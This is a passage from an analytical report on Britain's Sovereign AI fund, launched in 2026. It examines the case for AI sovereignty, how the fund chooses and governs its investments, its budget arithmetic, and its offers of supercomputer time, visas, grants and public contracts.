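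The next day, Kendall made security the main argument at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) warned that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier. The slogan now covered the government's whole package of help for AI companies. The "just" in Kendall's wording, "not just an AI taker", matters because Britain would still use foreign AI and welcome foreign investment. The aim was to reduce "over dependencies" and make Britain a "keystone" of global technology, a partner that others could not do without.

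### Access, influence and control

The goal that Leong gave Baroness Kidron, to access, influence and, where necessary, control critical AI, combines three different abilities.

Access means being able to use the AI that Britain needs, whoever makes it. A British hospital that uses an American model has access only as long as the supplier and the American government allow it. Doubleword, one of the companies in the launch announcement, makes that access more secure. According to the UK government, its software lets public bodies run models inside their own systems instead of on a foreign cloud platform.

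Influence means affecting how others build and supply AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find previously unknown security flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and confirmed that it could, as Kendall told the think tank. The tests gave Britain knowledge of the model and a chance to be heard, but Anthropic still owned it.

Control means deciding how a system runs and being able to keep it running without anyone else's permission. Cosine, another company from the launch, builds coding models that customers in defence and regulated industries can run entirely on their own machines.

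The most capable models are American, so using them gives Britain little control, while a model that Britain fully controls may be weaker. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka et al., 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, describes a three-way trade-off between control, capability and a coherent national strategy, and argues that no country can maximise all three. Leong's phrase "where necessary" does not specify when control is worth a loss of capability.

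Chambers' *What is sovereign AI and what is safe AI use* quotes another ministerial definition. In 2026 the AI minister defined sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to secure continued access to critical inputs and protect wider economic and security objectives, a definition that leaves out control.

### The "sovereign edge"

Sovereign AI made a similar choice in its May 2026 strategy. It preferred a "sovereign edge", a few fields in which British companies become indispensable to everybody else. The five fields it named are medical research, efficient computing, AI for science, "next gen" models, and AI governance and safety. It rejected a "sovereign wall", meaning self-sufficiency at every layer of the stack, because Britain might then miss the best foreign breakthroughs.

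The usual examples of such an edge are Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing them. Dan Howl of BCS, the professional body for computing, compared ASML's position to Iran's hold over the Strait of Hormuz (Martin, 2026, *We're Going To Need A Bigger Stick*). If Tarn, the imaginary startup from earlier, made a part that every American AI data centre needed, Washington would have a reason not to cut Britain off.

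This works only if customers can't quickly replace Tarn's part and the British government can influence where Tarn sells it. A small shareholding doesn't give the government that power, so the government would need export laws, and Tarn would have to keep its important work in Britain. Arm illustrates the difficulty. Kendall called its processor design the most widely used on earth, but Arm has been foreign-owned since 2016.

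The five fields also differ in how much leverage they could bring. A chip that made AI much cheaper to run might become hard to do without. British software for drug research could save lives and earn a lot of money, but other countries could probably manage without it.

### Testing the argument

The ministers' speeches and the fund's strategy together amount to an argument with five steps:

1. AI will matter greatly to Britain's prosperity and security.
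2. Depending on a few foreign companies for it is a risk.
3. British AI companies reduce that risk.
4. Too many of those companies will leave Britain, or sell to foreign buyers, without state help.
5. A fund of £500 million can change that.

A country can benefit from AI without making it. Clifford's plan cites an estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, but that gain comes from using AI, and Britain could get much of it with foreign products. Song and colleagues argue that widespread use will matter as much to a country's competitiveness as building the most advanced models. Making AI could bring further gains. Kendall calculated that 5% of a trillion-dollar market for AI chips would be worth $50 billion a year to Britain, but the 5% was a hope rather than a forecast.

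The best evidence that dependence is risky came two months after the launch. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because officials were worried about a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. British hospitals and financial firms lost tools they were using. Starmer's government asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

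Narayan cited the ban as evidence that Britain needed more "sovereign AI capability", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. In *UK Sovereign AI*, Hazell (2026), writing from the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, called the ban "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event". Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

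The risk is therefore real, but home production is only one way to reduce it. Rival models stayed available, so a business that could switch between suppliers lost less than one that relied on Anthropic. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and wanted countries to build more and diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Using several suppliers would have protected a business well against the June order, but would protect it much less against an order that covered every American AI company.

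British companies reduce the risk only if they can replace something Britain might lose, or give Britain leverage over those who might withhold it. Cosine comes closest to offering a replacement. It is working with BT, HSBC, Lloyds, BAE Systems and others to develop Lumen Sovereign, a coding model trained on Isambard-AI, according to The Next Web's *Britain's Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. Most of the fund's other companies do different work. Prima Mente, for example, studies brain diseases, so it could not offer a bank a replacement for Fable 5.

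British AI companies also depend on foreign suppliers. Isambard-AI runs on 5,400 chips from the American company Nvidia. The United States could block the sale of more, but it could not easily take back the ones in Bristol. A model that runs there is therefore still safer than one an American company supplies over the internet. The public sector's dependence on American cloud companies is harder to fix. Howl told Martin that the NHS, the Ministry of Defence, the tax authority, the police and the courts all rely on services such as Amazon's. The fund's small investments are unlikely to create a substitute.

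The evidence that companies leave for lack of state help is mixed. British startups do fall behind American ones in later funding rounds, and many turn to foreign investors. But venture funding for AI doubled to $7.9 billion in 2025, according to Sovereign AI, so the strongest companies can find money and may leave for other reasons. Howl blamed a small home market and a habit of selling up. In City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI*, Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, asked whether British companies were getting "real routes to revenue" and customers. Government contracts would do more about either problem than buying shares, which does little.

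Whether £500 million is enough depends partly on when the fund invests. Sovereign AI intends to invest early, in a few fields, and to add computing time and other help that private investors cannot match. It says it will not try to outspend larger economies. This strategy is plausible for a company with ten employees, which may well choose where to grow based on who helps it first. It is less so once a company has become indispensable, because the fund's stake will probably be tiny by then and foreign buyers will have noticed the company.

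The fund's two aims, profit and sovereignty, can also conflict. If an American company bought Tarn for £250 million, taxpayers would make a good return, but Britain would lose control of the kind of company the fund exists to keep. The May strategy has no rule for choosing between the two aims.

### Other views of sovereignty

Some business leaders think sovereignty requires control of computing power and models on a much larger scale. In September 2026 executives from Cosine, BT, PA Consulting, Leonardo and other companies asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The money would fund British data centres, power, networks and models through public investment, guaranteed contracts and co-investment. Several signatories stood to gain. Cosine had free computing time through the fund, and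 BT was building data centres for sovereign AI.

The main objection is cost. Song and colleagues report that the United States and China control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and consider self-sufficiency impossible for most countries. They also warn about "sovereignty as a service", in which technology companies sell local data centres and compliance tools that leave the customer as dependent as before. Supporters of control can reply that Britain needs only enough computing power and good enough models to keep essential services running in an emergency. Clifford wanted public computing power partly for this purpose, and expected it to be the smallest part of Britain's supply. This reply is convincing, but only as an argument for a reserve, which might cost far less than £20 billion.

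Kendall, Narayan and the Tony Blair Institute see sovereignty mainly as bargaining power. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who studies how governments use economic networks as weapons, told Martin that smaller powers should find alternative suppliers where possible and look for ways to push back under pressure. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said Britain must build technologies that others depend on.

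The June ban counts against this view, because Britain got no exemption even though it already had Arm's designs, DeepMind's headquarters and a respected AI Security Institute. Supporters could say that Britain therefore needs more leverage, and that the fund was only two months old. But leverage is useful only if a government is willing to use it, and Britain would find it hard to threaten the United States while its hospitals and armed forces relied on American technology.

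Others care less about who owns AI companies than about what the public can do with the technology. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, argued that a government lacks sovereignty if it cannot audit the algorithms that run its energy grids, challenge the terms on which companies handle health data, or insist that systems from different suppliers work together. It also warned that government departments and NHS trusts increasingly use AI through a single foreign supplier's platform. On this view, the state could buy shares in British startups and still become more dependent on American companies through its much larger spending. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from ai@cam, also at Cambridge, argued that investment in British AI has to come with changes in how Britain buys and uses the technology.

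These are good reasons to change public contracts, and the fund does not prevent that. But a right to inspect a system does not keep it running. Even if Britain had been able to audit Fable 5, the June order would still have cut off British access to it.

Open models, which anyone can download, offer better protection because nobody can switch off a copy that already runs on a hospital's own computers. Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister and Meta executive, recommended this approach in City AM's *UK is of 'marginal relevance'*. He sits on the board of Nscale, a data-centre company that could profit from it. He also said that the leading open models were all Chinese. Britain would keep the versions it had, but would depend on Chinese companies to publish better ones.

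In the same interview, days after the fund's launch, Clegg called Britain's sovereignty debate "slightly dishonest". He accepted that the country relied far too much on American technology, but said nobody sensible would train a large language model in Britain, because of its energy prices and copyright policy. Lord Sarfraz, a member of the House of Lords, had earlier called "truly sovereign AI" impossible and a distraction. At a conference in Saudi Arabia, he had met software executives who were selling "sovereign" products to other countries, and he saw nothing sovereign about the products.

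A sceptic could go further and call "sovereignty" a grander name for ordinary industrial policy, in which the state helps chosen industries grow. Clifford's comparison with postwar Japan and Singapore gives this some support. The best reply is that Kendall never promised complete independence, and that industrial policy can also make a country safer. Whether it does depends on the company being funded. A good British coding model would have been useful in June 2026. Twig Bio, which uses AI to design microbes for manufacturing, may be worth supporting, but mostly for economic reasons.

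## April 2026: the launch and how the fund chooses and invests

Liz Kendall launched the fund on the evening of 16 April 2026 at the King's Cross headquarters of Wayve, a London company that develops AI for self-driving cars. Tech.eu reported that the other speakers were James Wise, Kanishka Narayan, Wayve's chief executive Alex Kendall, and Meryem Arik, who runs Doubleword. The main announcements were the investment in Callosum and the computing time for six other companies. Liz Kendall said the fund had already made a second investment, evidently the one in Ineffable Intelligence that the government announced eleven days later. It had also signed five rights of first refusal.

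The government presented Wayve, which grew out of research at Cambridge, as an example for other startups and called it one of Europe's most valuable technology firms. Two engineers started the company with a smartphone on the roof of a Renault Twizy, a tiny electric car, and by the fund's launch it was worth £6.6 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government's £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026).

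But Wayve had also relied heavily on foreign money. It raised $1 billion from Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft in May 2024. The day before the launch, it raised another $60 million from chipmakers including AMD, Qualcomm and Arm, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs 'British winners'*. An investment of £10 million from Sovereign AI would have bought about 0.15% of Wayve at its April valuation.

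### From first meeting to decision

Some venture investors had predicted that a government fund would be slow and bureaucratic. At the launch, Wise responded with the example of an unnamed startup that had told the fund it was raising money. He said the team met the founders on a Monday, did due diligence on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took the founders out to celebrate on Thursday.

Due diligence is the checking an investor does before committing money. It covers whether the technology works, who owns the code and patents, what the company owes, and whether the founders are who they seem to be. It often takes weeks. Doing it in one day is less risky if the startup is a few months old and has almost no accounts to read, or if another investor in the round has already done much of the work. Wise also described only a decision to invest, and lawyers usually make further checks before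 the contract is signed. Still, the story is better evidence that the fund can move quickly than that it chooses well.

Startups can approach the fund through its website, and the investment team also looks for them. Michael Gaffney, a spokesperson for the fund, said it judged companies on technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to national priorities, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). It had no target for the number of companies. Wise said that each company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success". A company that made something vital for the police but could never sell it to anyone else would probably fail that test.

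An investment committee makes the decision. Narayan (2026) explained its authority in *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament on 22 May. The fund buys shares through British Technology Investments (BTI), a government-owned company. BTI's board lets the committee approve investments up to a set limit. The committee reports to that board every month, and it also reports to a Strategy Board that oversees the whole programme. In a second answer that day, Narayan added that BTI's board might decide "exceptional cases" itself. He did not give the limit or say what would count as exceptional.

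This delegated authority makes a three-day decision possible. For a deal below the limit, the committee doesn't have to wait for a board meeting or a minister's signature, and the board may hear about the deal only afterwards. BTI was already investing for NSSIF, the government's defence and security fund, according to the UK government's *British Technology Investments Ltd*.

### Market terms

Investing on market terms means the fund would, in a typical round, pay the same price per share as the private investors and get similar rights. Those investors are a weaker check on the price when Sovereign AI leads the round and negotiates the price itself.

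Investing on market terms also limits what the fund can ask for. Travers Smith noted that the fund uses incentives, rather than requirements, to keep companies in Britain. A founder with several offers would probably want a better price for promising never to move abroad, or would choose another investor.

### Who runs the fund and who answers for it

The fund has three senior figures. Wise, the chair, is still a partner at Balderton Capital. Suzanne Ashman, a venture capitalist, is the managing partner. She leads the fund's deals and chairs its investment committee. Josephine Kant, the head of ventures, previously worked at Google, Dogwood Ventures and Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in very young startups and trains their founders.

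The fund had already made two investments by the launch, when Ashman's appointment had not yet been announced, so somebody else may have chaired the committee for those. Wise's part in individual deals is also unclear. Narayan did not mention him in the second answer, which responded to a question specifically about the chair's role in approving investments.

Kendall called the fund "independent", with a committee free from political interference, but it is independent only in that ministers do not pick the companies. Sovereign AI is a team inside the government, its managing partner is a civil servant, and the state owns the company that buys the shares. Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and risk appetite, which is how much they are prepared to lose for the chance of a large gain, and they answer to Parliament for the results.

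This division of work is reasonable, and it partly answers the old objection that ministers favour certain places and industries. Its weakness is that the committee's freedom depends on a delegation from a state-owned company. A future government could probably narrow that delegation without passing a law.

Civil servants also answer for the money. A department's most senior official, the Permanent Secretary, is usually its principal accounting officer. At DSIT this was Emran Mian, who was personally accountable to Parliament for whether the department spent its money lawfully, properly and with good value, according to DSIT (2026). The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, audits the accounts and can investigate value for money.

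BTI also has its own board. In its July description of its public bodies, DSIT gave BTI as an example of a small organisation that receives "minimal funding". That description may have been out of date, but a board used to that scale would have a much bigger job supervising Sovereign AI.

Venture capital fits awkwardly with this system. If most of a fund's companies fail, an official who has to defend every loss will prefer safe companies, whose returns can never cover those losses. An agreed risk appetite helps, because auditors can then judge the whole portfolio against the risk ministers agreed to accept. The committee's monthly reports cover the portfolio as well as individual deals.

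### Rules on spending, subsidies and pay

*Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook for public spending, applies to the fund. DSIT needed Treasury approval for any programme that would cost £300 million or more in capital, and for spending of any size that was "novel, contentious, or repercussive". Repercussive spending could set an expensive precedent elsewhere in government. The £500 million fund is above the £300 million threshold, and a single £10 million investment might also need approval if it were unusual.

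British law also restricts subsidies, meaning public support on better terms than a company could find in the market. Buying shares at the price private investors pay is generally not a subsidy, so investing on market terms protects the fund legally as well as commercially. Grants are more likely to count as subsidies. DSIT considered the subsidy rules before it approved any grant, and the fund's own grants usually cover no more than half the cost of a commercial project, according to Sovereign AI (2026).

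Partners in a private venture fund can become rich from carried interest, their share of the profits. Civil Service pay does not ordinarily include carried interest, and the Treasury controls very high public salaries. A civil servant who backed a company as successful as DeepMind would probably gain little personally. That could make it difficult to keep good investors, though more than 60 candidates applied for Ashman's job.

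### The five priority sectors

The fund's home page lists five priority sectors, and Sovereign AI gives a reason for each.

| Sector | What it covers | The fund's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | New kinds of chip, and software that makes different chips work together efficiently | All AI progress depends on computing power, and Britain is strong in chip design and systems research |
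| Foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) | New designs and training methods that do not need a technology giant's budget | Britain has many machine-learning researchers and a growing number of founders from leading AI laboratories |
| Health and life sciences | Drug discovery and other medical uses of AI | Britain has health data on a whole population, connected networks for clinical trials, an established route to approval, and the NHS |
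| Scientific discovery | Tools for designing materials and proteins, and for automating experiments | Britain has the densest cluster of scientific ability outside the United States and China, and toolmakers gain lasting influence over how discoveries happen |
| Trust, safety and assurance | Ways to test and monitor AI systems | Britain has the AI Security Institute and strong safety research, and can set the conditions for trusting models that others build |

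In its May strategy, Sovereign AI set two conditions for a sector: Britain should already be strong in it, and government backing should be able to be decisive. Most of these reasons address only the first condition. The second is most plausible in health, where the state runs the NHS, and in assurance, where it employs many of the testers and can write the rules. It is less plausible for foundation models, where free computing time helps but private investors also want to back well-known researchers.

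The sectors cover a large part of the AI industry but do not include defence or self-driving, which is Wayve's field. The fund's grants programme, however, lists defence and national security as a sixth area. The fund has said it will update its priorities as the technology changes.

### Cheque size

The fund has published two ranges for its cheque size. When it opened, its mission page, *Building Britain's AI Future*, gave a range of £1 million to £20 million. The news site 150sec also reported a £20 million maximum from the fund's website that month. The home page later gave £1 million to £10 million, but its hidden description for search engines still listed £20 million.

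The lower range appears to be the current one. On 27 April the UK government said that typical investments would be around £1 million to £10 million, though "every company's circumstances will be different". The May strategy also gave a maximum of £10 million. At the launch, Tech.eu had reported a narrower range of £5 million to £10 million, mostly for seed and Series A rounds. £10 million therefore seems to be the usual maximum rather than a fixed limit. The government withholds the individual amounts as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check whether the fund has exceeded it.

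### How much of the £500 million is for shares

The launch announcement also mentioned a "£282 million offer" to support startups' research and development, without explaining whether this was part of the £500 million or extra money. If it is part of the £500 million, only £218 million is left for buying shares.

Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, said the £282 million sits alongside the £500 million. It estimated that the fund would back about 25 companies, which assumes that the fund spends all £500 million on shares, at £20 million per company. Some official wording supports the idea that the two sums are separate. Narayan told Parliament in March that the £500 million was for investing in companies, and Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* says the grants for datasets and laboratories sit "alongside our fund".

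There is stronger evidence that the £500 million covers more than equity investment. According to WiredGov's *New package puts AI at the heart of "national renewal"*, the government said in November 2025 that the Unit's £500 million was for investing in companies, creating assets such as data, and working with frontier AI companies. In another answer titled *Sovereign AI Fund*, on 8 June 2026, Narayan (2026) said that "around £500 million" backed a combination of equity investment, computing access, research funding and government contracts. *From strategy to spend* (2026), by the law firm CMS, also includes the grants in the £500 million Unit.

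The department's budget also suggests that the research offer came out of the Unit's £500 million. In a memorandum to Parliament that May, DSIT (2026) reported that it had received no additional Treasury funding since the 2025 Spending Review, which had given the Unit up to £500 million. DSIT could have found another £282 million elsewhere in its own budget, but that explanation is less simple. None of these sources states the split, so the £218 million figure is probably right but unconfirmed.

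Of the £282 million, the fund planned to spend up to £160 million on grants for datasets and automated laboratories over four years, subject to approval. Another £100 million was for government contracts with AI companies, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. That leaves at least £22 million unexplained. If the £282 million is inside the budget, 56% of the original £500 million was for something other than shares. The fund planned the grants even though Wise had written in February that the Unit was "not a grant-making institution", as Computer Weekly reported.

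The table shows how many investments each version of the budget would pay for, excluding running costs and the later increase in the fund's size.

| Size of each cheque | If £218 million is for shares | If all £500 million is for shares |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 218 | 500 |
| £5 million | 43 | 100 |
| £10 million | 21 | 50 |
| £20 million | 10 | 25 |

### Money for later rounds

Forty-three investments of £5 million would be a respectable portfolio for a venture fund, but they would use almost all of the £218 million. That would leave almost nothing for follow-on investment, which means buying more shares in the same companies as they grow. The five rights of first refusal from the launch also have little value unless the fund has cash to use them. Using all five at £5 million each would cost £25 million, more than a tenth of the £218 million.

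Suppose the fund keeps half of the £218 million for later rounds. The other £109 million pays for 21 first investments of £5 million. Suppose one of those companies then grows as Tarn did, but on five times the scale. The fund buys a tenth of it for £5 million in the seed round. To keep its tenth, the fund must spend another £5 million at Series A and £25 million at Series B. The reserve would cover only three such companies, and the £25 million cheque would be well above the fund's usual ceiling.

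The fund will therefore usually have to let its stakes shrink. Wise said the fund would introduce founders to leading investors when they needed larger rounds, and that founders would have a "hotline" to the British Business Bank. As with Tarn, shrinking stakes need not hurt the fund's profits, but they would leave the state with the least influence over the most important companies.

Government budgeting makes it harder to keep a reserve. A private fund can draw money from its investors over many years, but a department gets money for each financial year and usually needs the Treasury's agreement to carry much of it forward. DSIT's capital budgets were set only until 2029-30. A startup that raised its seed round in 2028 might not reach Series B until 2031 or 2032, so any follow-on money would depend on a future Spending Review.

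### Where the profits would go

*James Wise*, Anglofuturism's summary of an interview with Wise, reports that he described the fund as one in which the taxpayer takes the losses and keeps the gains. Gaffney was more confident, telling EMEA Finance that the fund would create a return for the Exchequer, the government's central account. Neither explained whether Sovereign AI could reinvest the proceeds when it sold shares. Departments generally need Treasury permission to keep such income. Without that permission, even a very successful fund would need new public money once it had spent its budget.

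The question may not matter for years, because most large profits would come from companies that take a decade to sell or list. Narayan said in May that the main tests of the fund's value for money were whether it helped important AI companies grow and stay in Britain, attracted private capital, and strengthened the wider industry. None of these measures profit, so the fund could do well on all three and still lose money. Narayan also mentioned financial oversight but set no target for the return.

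## Computing time, visas, grants and public contracts

Founders with several interested investors don't need the government's money, so Sovereign AI competes for deals by offering things private investors can't, such as time on a national supercomputer, a quick visa decision from the Home Office or a contract with the Ministry of Defence. It also gives some of this help to companies it owns no shares in.

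### The national supercomputers

The AI Research Resource has machines in Bristol and Cambridge. The government will have invested about £350 million in two of them, Isambard-AI and Dawn, by 2030, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith, another Cambridge machine, instead of Dawn.

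The fund's companies get their computing time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that is much larger than Dawn. Isambard-AI cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU. Four chips make up a node, and fast connections between the 1,362 nodes let many of them work on one model. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (2025) reports that the project took under 18 months, while such machines often take three to five years.

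The government opened these machines to startups more widely in March 2026. It valued the access at around £20 million a year, according to Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups*.

To get computing time through the fund, a company must do substantial AI research and development in Britain. Sovereign AI then assesses the company's relevance to British capability, the quality and ambition of its research, its path to growth, and its need for large amounts of computing power. In April the UK government said the fund would keep assessing applications as they arrived, but Sovereign AI had closed the first round by early September.

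Companies can also get free computing time without the fund. Small and medium-sized businesses can apply for 20,000 GPU hours, to use within three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the UK's main public funder of research. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours per project, a higher maximum than the fund's, from a total of about 8 million. Applicants had to choose between the call and the fund. The call closed on 17 July, according to govukdiff (2026), a log of changes to government web pages.

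### What a million GPU hours is worth

A million GPU hours is equivalent to running 114 GPUs for a year, or the whole of Isambard-AI for just over a week. For comparison, the University of Bristol reported in mid-2025 that almost 60 research projects had together used about 100,000 hours that year on the first, smaller part of the machine.

AI Tech Connect's *What Is the Sovereign AI Unit?* estimates that a million hours would cost roughly £1 million to £2 million from a commercial cloud company, based on typical rents for Nvidia's H100 chip. Fergus Finn's *Throughputmaxxing*, an engineering post about his company Doubleword's work on Isambard-AI, says the GPU in each of the machine's chips performs about as well as an H100, so the comparison is fair. At that price, the fund's largest computing award is worth about as much as its smallest equity investments.

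An hour on Isambard-AI in Bristol may be worth somewhat less than this suggests. In one test, Finn found that a software power limit held each GPU to 583 trillion calculations a second, compared with the advertised 990 trillion. Rented chips also tend to fall short of their advertised speed, so the real disadvantage is probably smaller than those figures imply. Isambard-AI's chips are a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can work directly with the very compact numbers that some recent models use.

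The cost to the state is harder to estimate. If Isambard-AI ran constantly for five years, its £225 million cost would come to about 94p per GPU hour. Electricity would add about 18p, assuming 20p per kilowatt-hour and the machine's full power of 5 megawatts. Staff and idle time would raise the total. The research that other people could have done with the same hours may be worth more than the money spent.

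Training a leading general-purpose model takes far more computing time than the fund offers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU hours to train V3, released in December 2024, and Meta reported 30.84 million for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. Developers of the strongest models of late 2026 don't usually publish this figure, but it is almost certainly much higher.

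| Amount of computing | GPU hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI's award for small and medium-sized businesses | 20,000 | under 4 hours |
| The fund's maximum for one startup | 1 million | 7.6 days |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.788 million | 21 days |
| Training the largest Llama 3.1 | 30.84 million | 236 days |
| Everything Isambard-AI can supply in a year | 47.7 million | 1 year |
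| Applications to the fund by June 2026 | over 67 million | about 17 months |

The third and fourth rows are only a rough guide, because DeepSeek and Meta used slightly different chips. Even so, no startup could train a rival to today's best general models with the fund's allocation alone. A million hours is much more useful for a specialised model, such as one that predicts how cells behave, or for research into making AI cheaper to run. In the work Finn described, Doubleword used a single node to roughly triple the amount of text an existing model could produce per second. A month on that node would use less than 3,000 GPU hours.

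Applicants asked for more computing time than Isambard-AI could supply in a year, even if every academic researcher stopped using it. Sovereign AI responded in June by doubling the time available to its startups, but didn't say how many hours they would get. If the original supply was the £20 million a year announced in March, and officials priced an hour at £2, doubling it would give 20 million hours a year, less than a third of what applicants requested.

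### The right of first refusal

Some of the companies that received computing time gave the fund a right of first refusal in return, which Kendall said applied to their next funding round. The UK government said these agreements would ensure that the public "captures value" from its supercomputers. It didn't say how many shares the fund could buy, or how long it would have to decide.

Suppose Tarn, the imaginary startup, gets a million GPU hours after its seed round. Sovereign AI doesn't own any shares in Tarn yet, but Tarn agrees to offer it up to 500,000 shares in the Series A. Tarn uses the computing time to train a working model. A private venture firm then offers to buy all 2.5 million Series A shares at £4 each, or £10 million in total. Before accepting, Tarn must offer 500,000 of them to Sovereign AI at the same price, and the fund has ten working days to reply.

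If the fund accepts, it pays £2 million for 4% of Tarn, and the private firm gets 2 million shares. When Tarn later sells Series B shares at £16, the fund's stake is worth £8 million on paper. If the fund declines, the private firm buys all the shares on offer, and the taxpayer gets none in return for computing time worth perhaps £2 million.

In this example the fund gets a place in the round but no discount. The place is valuable if investors are competing to get in, but nearly worthless if Tarn is struggling to attract them. The government could have asked instead for a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. With a warrant at Tarn's seed price of £1 a share, the fund could pay £500,000 for shares that other investors were buying for £2 million. The public would share in growth that its own supercomputer had helped produce. Founders would have liked this less, and some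 might have looked for computing time elsewhere.

A right of first refusal costs Tarn no cash, but it can make the next round harder to arrange. The private firm wanted 20% of the company but may end up with only 16% after negotiating the price and checking the technology, and some firms won't lead a round for a stake that small. Tarn could create more shares to satisfy both investors, but this would dilute the founders further. If the fund declines, the private firm may wonder what it knows, because it has already examined Tarn once. Giving the fund a short deadline and a low limit on the number of shares it can buy would reduce these problems.

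### Moving people and companies to Britain

The government promised every company in the fund's portfolio visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for foreign researchers. The quick decision is in effect the Home Office's existing "super priority" service, according to Lewis Silkin's *New Sovereign Venture Fund offers immigration benefits for international AI talent* (2026). The fund can also ask the Home Office to sort out a delayed application, and can introduce companies to the Global Talent Taskforce, a government team that recruits leading researchers and entrepreneurs from abroad.

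To get a free visa for an employee, a company pays the visa fee, health surcharge and employers' charges, then claims them back once the visa has arrived and the employee has started work in a British research and development job. Sovereign AI will refund these costs for up to ten hires at a company whose shares it has bought, and up to five at a company that has only received computing time, a grant or a contract. Companies must apply for the smaller allowance and show, among other things, that they have strong ties to Britain. The scheme runs until 31 March 2030.

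These costs come to between £3,000 and £14,000 per person, according to Lewis Silkin, so ten refunds are worth £30,000 to £140,000. That is useful to a small company but small compared with an investment of several million pounds. Osborne Clarke's *Visa fees reimbursement introduced for scale-ups in clean energy, life sciences* (2026) describes a separate government scheme that refunds other growing companies up to £5,000 per hire and £25,000 per company each year. A company can't claim from both.

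The government didn't create a new visa for AI researchers, so the fund's recruits must qualify under the existing rules. A Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from a licensed employer and, for most first-time applicants, a salary of at least £41,700. A Global Talent visa has no minimum salary, but applicants normally need endorsement from an approved body. Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls the standard for that endorsement "extremely high". It also argues that the conditions of the Innovator Founder visa, which is for people starting a business, deter some applicants.

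The one-day promise covers only the decision. It doesn't shorten the time needed to get an endorsement or an employer's licence, and it doesn't help a researcher who doesn't meet the conditions. Mishcon de Reya welcomed the fund's offer but doubted that it would help many people outside the companies the fund supports.

Kendall also promised to pay the legal fees of any startup working with the fund that wanted to "flip" into a British company. Some startups register in the United States because American investors prefer it. In a typical flip, the owners set up a British company and exchange their old shares for shares in the new one, which becomes the parent. This doesn't by itself bring jobs to Britain. Mishcon de Reya warned that moving a company across borders is a "high-stakes legal and tax operation" and said the scope of the offer was still limited. Legal fees may not be the main obstacle,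 since a flip can also leave shareholders with a tax bill.

### Grants for datasets and laboratories

The Strategic Assets Grants Programme pays for resources that many AI companies could use but that one company might not build alone, starting with datasets and automated laboratories. CMS compared these to public goods, because they lower costs for companies that didn't pay for them. Private investors have little reason to fund something that also helps their competitors.

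The first round opened on launch day with £9 million, enough for nine grants of the minimum £1 million or one of the maximum £9 million. British companies, universities, charities and other research organisations could apply, and foreign organisations could join as partners.

The share of the cost that the grant covers depends on who will benefit. If a university wants to build a £4 million dataset for everyone to use, the grant can cover all the eligible costs. A company that plans to make money from the same dataset would usually get £2 million. It could get up to £2.8 million if the project would not go ahead otherwise and many others would be able to use the result. The rest must come from private sources, so a company can't use other public money to cover its share.

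Applicants first send a short expression of interest, which officials aim to check within three working days. Those who pass submit a full application, which must score at least four out of five on each of feasibility, impact, management and value for money. The fund's investment committee then judges how well the project fits the fund's strategy and makes the final decision. Full applications were due on 7 May or 5 June, three or seven weeks after the programme opened, which left little time for several universities and companies to agree on who would build a laboratory and who could use it.

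Sovereign AI expected to answer the last applicants about a month after the June deadline. It hoped to open the larger programme, worth up to £160 million, later in 2026. Its current page for applicants shows the first round as closed, but doesn't list any winners or a date for the larger programme.

Even a successful grant might not give British companies much of an advantage. Foreign companies could probably use an open dataset too, as they can with OpenBind's. An automated laboratory is easier to reserve for British startups, because its managers have to choose which experiments to run. But a fully publicly funded laboratory would have to offer access without discrimination, which may limit how far its managers could favour local companies.

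### Government as a customer

A startup earns revenue from a government contract without giving up any shares, and a working product in a hospital or an army unit can help persuade other customers. But public bodies often want suppliers with large reserves and a long record, which a young company doesn't have.

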